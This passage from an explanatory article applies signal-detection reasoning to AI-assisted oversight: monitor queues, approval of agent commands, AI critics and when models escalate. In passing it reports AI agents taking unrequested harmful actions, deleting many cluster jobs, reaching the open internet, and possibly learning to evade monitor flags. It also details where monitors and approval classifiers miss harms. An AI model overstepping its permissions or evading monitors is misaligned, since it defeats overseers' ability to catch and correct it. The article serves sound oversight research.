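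A 0.2% limit on misses among cleared cases can still allow an aide to miss a large share of the real problems. Suppose 66 of 10,000 screening examinations are of women with cancer, and the aide clears 9,000 of the examinations. If 0.2% of the cleared examinations were misses, the aide would miss 18 cancers, more than a quarter of the total.

The calculation also assumes that the blind reviewer finds every problem in the sample. In the earlier example of conspicuous and subtle problems, aide A cleared only subtle problems, and the reviewer noticed just 20% of them. If this reviewer checks 1,500 cleared cases and finds nothing, the clinic can only be confident that the rate is below about 1%. The clinic would need more thorough tests, several reviewers, or a record of what happened to the patients later.

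### Figures that mislead

Clinics often find out whether a patient had a problem only if someone escalated the case. Every problem they know about is then one they caught, so their sensitivity seems to be 100%. If a clinic lowers the aide's threshold, it will discover problems it would previously have missed, so its patients may seem to have become sicker. Dreyfuss and Hoong explain that a bank, by contrast, finds out whether the applicants it approved repaid, but not whether the ones it rejected would have. It can therefore count its misses but not its false alarms.

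Tests that contain too many real problems make reviewers look more careful than they are. Kunar cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Such tests also make the aide look better, so reviewers may sensibly comply with it more. If half of all cases were real problems, 76% of aide B's flags would be correct, compared with 6.1% at the usual base rate of 2%.

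Finally, a reviewer can agree with the aide often and still have poor judgment. With aide A, a reviewer who never escalated anything would agree with the aide in 9,350 of 10,000 cases and miss all 200 real problems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A single agreement rate can't separate the two, so the clinic has to count accepted correct advice and accepted incorrect advice separately.

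## What does the evidence mean for people who oversee AI systems with AI help?

AI companies now use many *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task by itself, for instance by writing code, running commands and checking the results. Agents make mistakes and sometimes do things nobody asked for. They work too fast for people to watch every step, so people use more AI to help oversee them. This puts an overseer in much the same position as a radiologist reading a mammogram that software has marked.

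AI commonly helps people oversee AI systems in three ways. A monitoring model reads records of what agents have done and flags suspicious runs for a person. An agent asks its user for permission before it acts. An AI critic lists faults in work that a person must accept or reject, such as a computer program.

| | Escalation | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reviewer sends a run to incident investigators | Nobody investigates a harmful run | Investigators spend time on a harmless run |
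| Approval | User refuses the action or stops to check it | User approves a harmful action | User refuses a harmless action |
| Criticism | Person sends the work back | Person accepts faulty work | Person sends back sound work |

Unlike a flag, a permission request usually appears before every action of a certain kind, harmful or not, so it gives the user almost no information about the risk of a particular action. The user has to judge that action unaided unless other software has checked it first.

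### What the laboratories report about monitoring

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on its monitoring of internal traffic. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its monitors cover between 0.02% and 100% of this traffic, depending on the type. A second automated stage removes probable false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers.

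Sampling limits what any monitor can catch. A monitor that recognises 95% of harmful runs but reads only 1% of all runs will catch fewer than one in a hundred harmful runs. According to rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents, though this probably happened after the 0.2% figure.

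OpenAI also puts several automated steps before the human one. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

When the research group GovAI examined reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither company had published the data needed to measure reviewers' thresholds. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence of how well the monitor works if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI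 asks companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Without the second figure, outsiders can't tell how well reviewers respond to true flags. A company would also have to hide some flags from reviewers to find out whether the flags change their decisions.

The number of flags can be enormous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched that many past transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to review them. Anthropic used its own models to examine the flagged transcripts. Even if each of the four models it found accounted for 100 flagged transcripts, fewer than one flag in 20,000 would have been correct.

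### A queue with room for 300 reviews

Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs in a week, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor checks every run with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags about 1,019 runs, of which 19 are harmful, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 1.9%. The team has time to review 300 runs.

If reviewers take flagged runs in no particular order, they will see 29% of them, including five or six harmful ones. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, but the sensitivity of the whole system is at most about 28%. Tuning the monitor to miss fewer harmful runs lowers that limit. At a specificity of 98%, a monitor with the same discrimination would flag more than 19 of the 20 harmful runs, but it would flag about 2,000 runs in total, and the 300 reviews would cover only about three of the harmful ones.

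Ranking the flags by risk largely solves the problem. If the monitor's scores follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, the 300 highest-scoring runs will include about 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The lowest-scoring of those 300 has a 0.45% chance of being harmful. This is the team's effective threshold for review, and it corresponds to treating a miss as about 220 times as bad as a needless review.

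The team may say it weighs misses against needless reviews quite differently. If it considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a needless review, p* is 0.1% and it should review about 860 runs. If it doubles that ratio to 2,000, it should review even more, but with the same staff it will still review 300. Only more reviewers, quicker reviews or a better monitor can change the outcome.

Reviewers who work faster may recognise fewer of the harmful runs they see. If 300 careful reviews take 30 minutes each, reviewing all 1,019 flags in the same total time leaves just under nine minutes for each. Suppose a careful reviewer recognises 90% of harmful runs and so finds 16 of the 18 on the ranked list. A hurried reviewer would have to recognise 16 of the 19 flagged ones, or 84%, to match that.

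### Approving an agent's commands

The best figures on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, though they may have many reasons besides danger.

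Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring, blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated approval software, a language model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

We can't calculate d′ or c for this experiment because its false-alarm rate wasn't reported. If the testers refused harmless commands 3% of the time, about as often as ordinary users refuse requests, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. Those values would mean they were both poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to refuse.

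The testers would also have added little as a second check. The software allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers blocked only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the dangerous commands that the software blocked. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Letting either the testers or the software block a command would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

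Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like alert fatigue. Testers who have seen 50 harmless commands have some reason to expect another, but that is a weak excuse for approving a clearly dangerous one. But the testers had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in interrupting customers less often. The result is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing the danger, but weaker evidence of how often engineers do so when their own files are at risk.

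Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users chose their own approval mode, so differences in users or tasks could explain some of the gap, and the harm ratings came from a model.

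### A cautious filter with a second look

Anthropic's approval software itself combines a generously tuned aide with a more careful reviewer, although both are AI. A fast first stage has instructions to block an action if in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates of an earlier version:

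| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the correct flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would be better only if a miss were at least 780 times as bad as a needless block. If one in 100 is dangerous, a miss would have to be at least 77 times as bad.

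The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%. It also depends heavily on which cases are tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the software missed 81% in an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the software had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. The company advises against replacing careful human review with the software where the stakes are high.

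When the software blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks were independent, a harmless agent would need to attempt about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20. A request to step in is much more informative when it is this rare than when it appears before every command. But one misunderstood task can cause several false blocks together, so the request is weaker evidence of a real problem than that calculation suggests.

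### AI critics

An AI critic's flag is a claim about a particular fault. The best-known early test is OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

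A false bug report does little harm if the person can quickly run the code and see that it works. A bug the critic doesn't flag is more dangerous, like a cancer that mammography software leaves unmarked. The CriticGPT results don't show whether people searched less carefully where the critic flagged nothing.

In later research, many AI critics have become judges, which give a verdict instead of a list of faults. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 26 AI judges of code whose verdicts could change with irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers. A person can't check a verdict alone as easily as a claim that a particular line of code is wrong.

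Ham and colleagues propose a way to use such judges for the narrower purpose of testing whether the overall fault rate is at one level or another. Their procedure selects the AI, a person or both to judge each item, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, it cut the cost of testing by up to 39% compared with the cheaper of using only people or only AI. A company can use it to check whether too many programs are faulty, but it isn't designed to find each faulty one.

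### When the agent decides whether to ask

Some agents also decide when to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied this choice in eight language models from four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it.

Suppose escalating always costs c_ℓ in human labour, acting on a wrong prediction costs c_w, and acting on a right one costs nothing. By the same comparison of costs that gives p*, the model should escalate when its probability of being right is below

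τ* = 1 − c_ℓ / c_w

If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. (The cost ratio in p* would be 3, not 4, because the model saves the labour cost when it wrongly acts.)

The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for each kind of case, then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. The last column below shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be to justify that threshold.

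| | Escalates half the time at | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A figure over 100% comes from extending a fitted line and means the model tended to escalate even when the rule was almost always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and case type.

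An overseer should therefore interpret a request for help according to which model sent it. A request from GPT-5-mini suggests real doubt, while one from Llama 3.3 70B is weak evidence of it, like a flag from a triage tool that flags almost everything. These models are weaker than the best current ones, so their particular thresholds for asking for help will be out of date, but a newer model could have a threshold as high or as low as any of theirs.

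Telling a model how costly errors are relative to escalations can help it decide when to escalate. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, it chose correctly between acting and escalating 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%. With more reasoning as well, it reached 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved with the cost information alone (from 62.0% to 63.9%) but reached 78.8% when it could also reason at length.

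Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without that figure, it made up its own estimates and scored about 84%. An agent in real use rarely receives a reliable estimate of its chance of being wrong.

The formula also assumes that the person who receives the case gets it right. If the person catches only a share h of the model's errors and never spoils a correct action, the model should escalate when its chance of error is above c_ℓ / (h × c_w). If an error is 20 times as bad as an escalation, this threshold is 5% for a person who catches every error but 37% for one who catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did, so poor human review makes many escalations not worth making.

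### What carries over from medicine

Much of the evidence about how people respond to decision aids comes from medicine. Some of it should apply to people who review AI agents because, like clinicians, they face rare problems, many false flags and too little time. But three differences make the results harder to transfer.

People who oversee AI systems may never learn that a run was harmful, whereas a hospital often learns later what it missed because an overlooked tumour grows or a patient gets worse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found one January incident only in August. In another case, which rud.is describes, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on a computing cluster, and people found out from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Overseers may therefore have to check a reviewer's decisions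 against test cases with known answers, where a clinic could use patient outcomes.

Base rates can also be far lower in AI oversight, so a sample that is informative in a clinic can be nearly useless. In the queue example, 0.02% of runs are harmful, whereas 0.66% of American screening examinations involve cancer. The monitor clears about 99,000 runs, one of them harmful, and a random check of 1,500 would have a 98.5% chance of missing it. If the check found no harmful runs, the upper limit on their rate would be 0.2%, which would still allow almost 200 among the cleared runs.

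Unlike tumours, AI models may change in response to the software that checks them. If training rewards a model for runs that the monitor doesn't flag, the model may learn to avoid flags instead of avoiding harm. Past sensitivity is therefore a less reliable guide to what a missing flag means for an AI monitor than for a mammography system. Anthropic says it modified one monitor used during training so that models wouldn't have an incentive to evade flags.

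The personal consequences may also differ. A radiologist who rejects a flag may fear a lawsuit, which is a reason to recall the woman. A programmer who refuses an agent's action delays their own work immediately, while the harm from approving it may fall later on somebody else. That would make the programmer less willing to escalate than the company would like. Nobody seems to have measured how strong either pressure is among people who oversee AI.

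People's response to an aide may also change over time. In the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, needed less evidence in the second half than in the first. People without AI showed no such change. The participants were not overseers, and the second half gave no feedback, but the result is a reason to measure reviewers' thresholds more than once.

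### Recommendations and how well the evidence supports them

In the table, "direct" means someone has tested the point on AI systems or the people who oversee them. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from medicine or other human decisions, and "theory" means the recommendation follows from a model or calculation.

| Recommendation | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check agents' routine actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one | Direct | Software blocked 89% of dangerous commands and testers 13.6%, but in the maker's own test |
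| Measure how readily an agent escalates before using it | Direct | Thresholds varied widely even within model families |
| Rank flags by risk when there are more than people can review | Theory | In the queue example, ranking triples the harmful runs reviewed |
| Set the number of reviewers from the costs of errors, not the other way round | Theory | Capacity otherwise overrides the stated cost of a miss |
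| Plant test cases and count how many reviewers escalate | Analogy | Screening studies found cancers that readers missed after software cleared them |
| Have people judge work before seeing a critic's list if the critic is often wrong | Analogy | Untrained mammogram readers missed fewer cancers this way |
| Don't penalise reviewers more for a miss just because the monitor had flagged the run | Theory | The extra penalty can make reviewers escalate cases they have good reason to pass |

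Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under amendments agreed in 2026, the duty will start applying in December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A company's monitoring of its own coding agents may well fall outside both groups.

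Article 14's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, is modest. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake. People in the coloured-dots experiments relied on their aide too little even though they knew how reliable it was, and a warning about automation bias could make such people rely on it even less.
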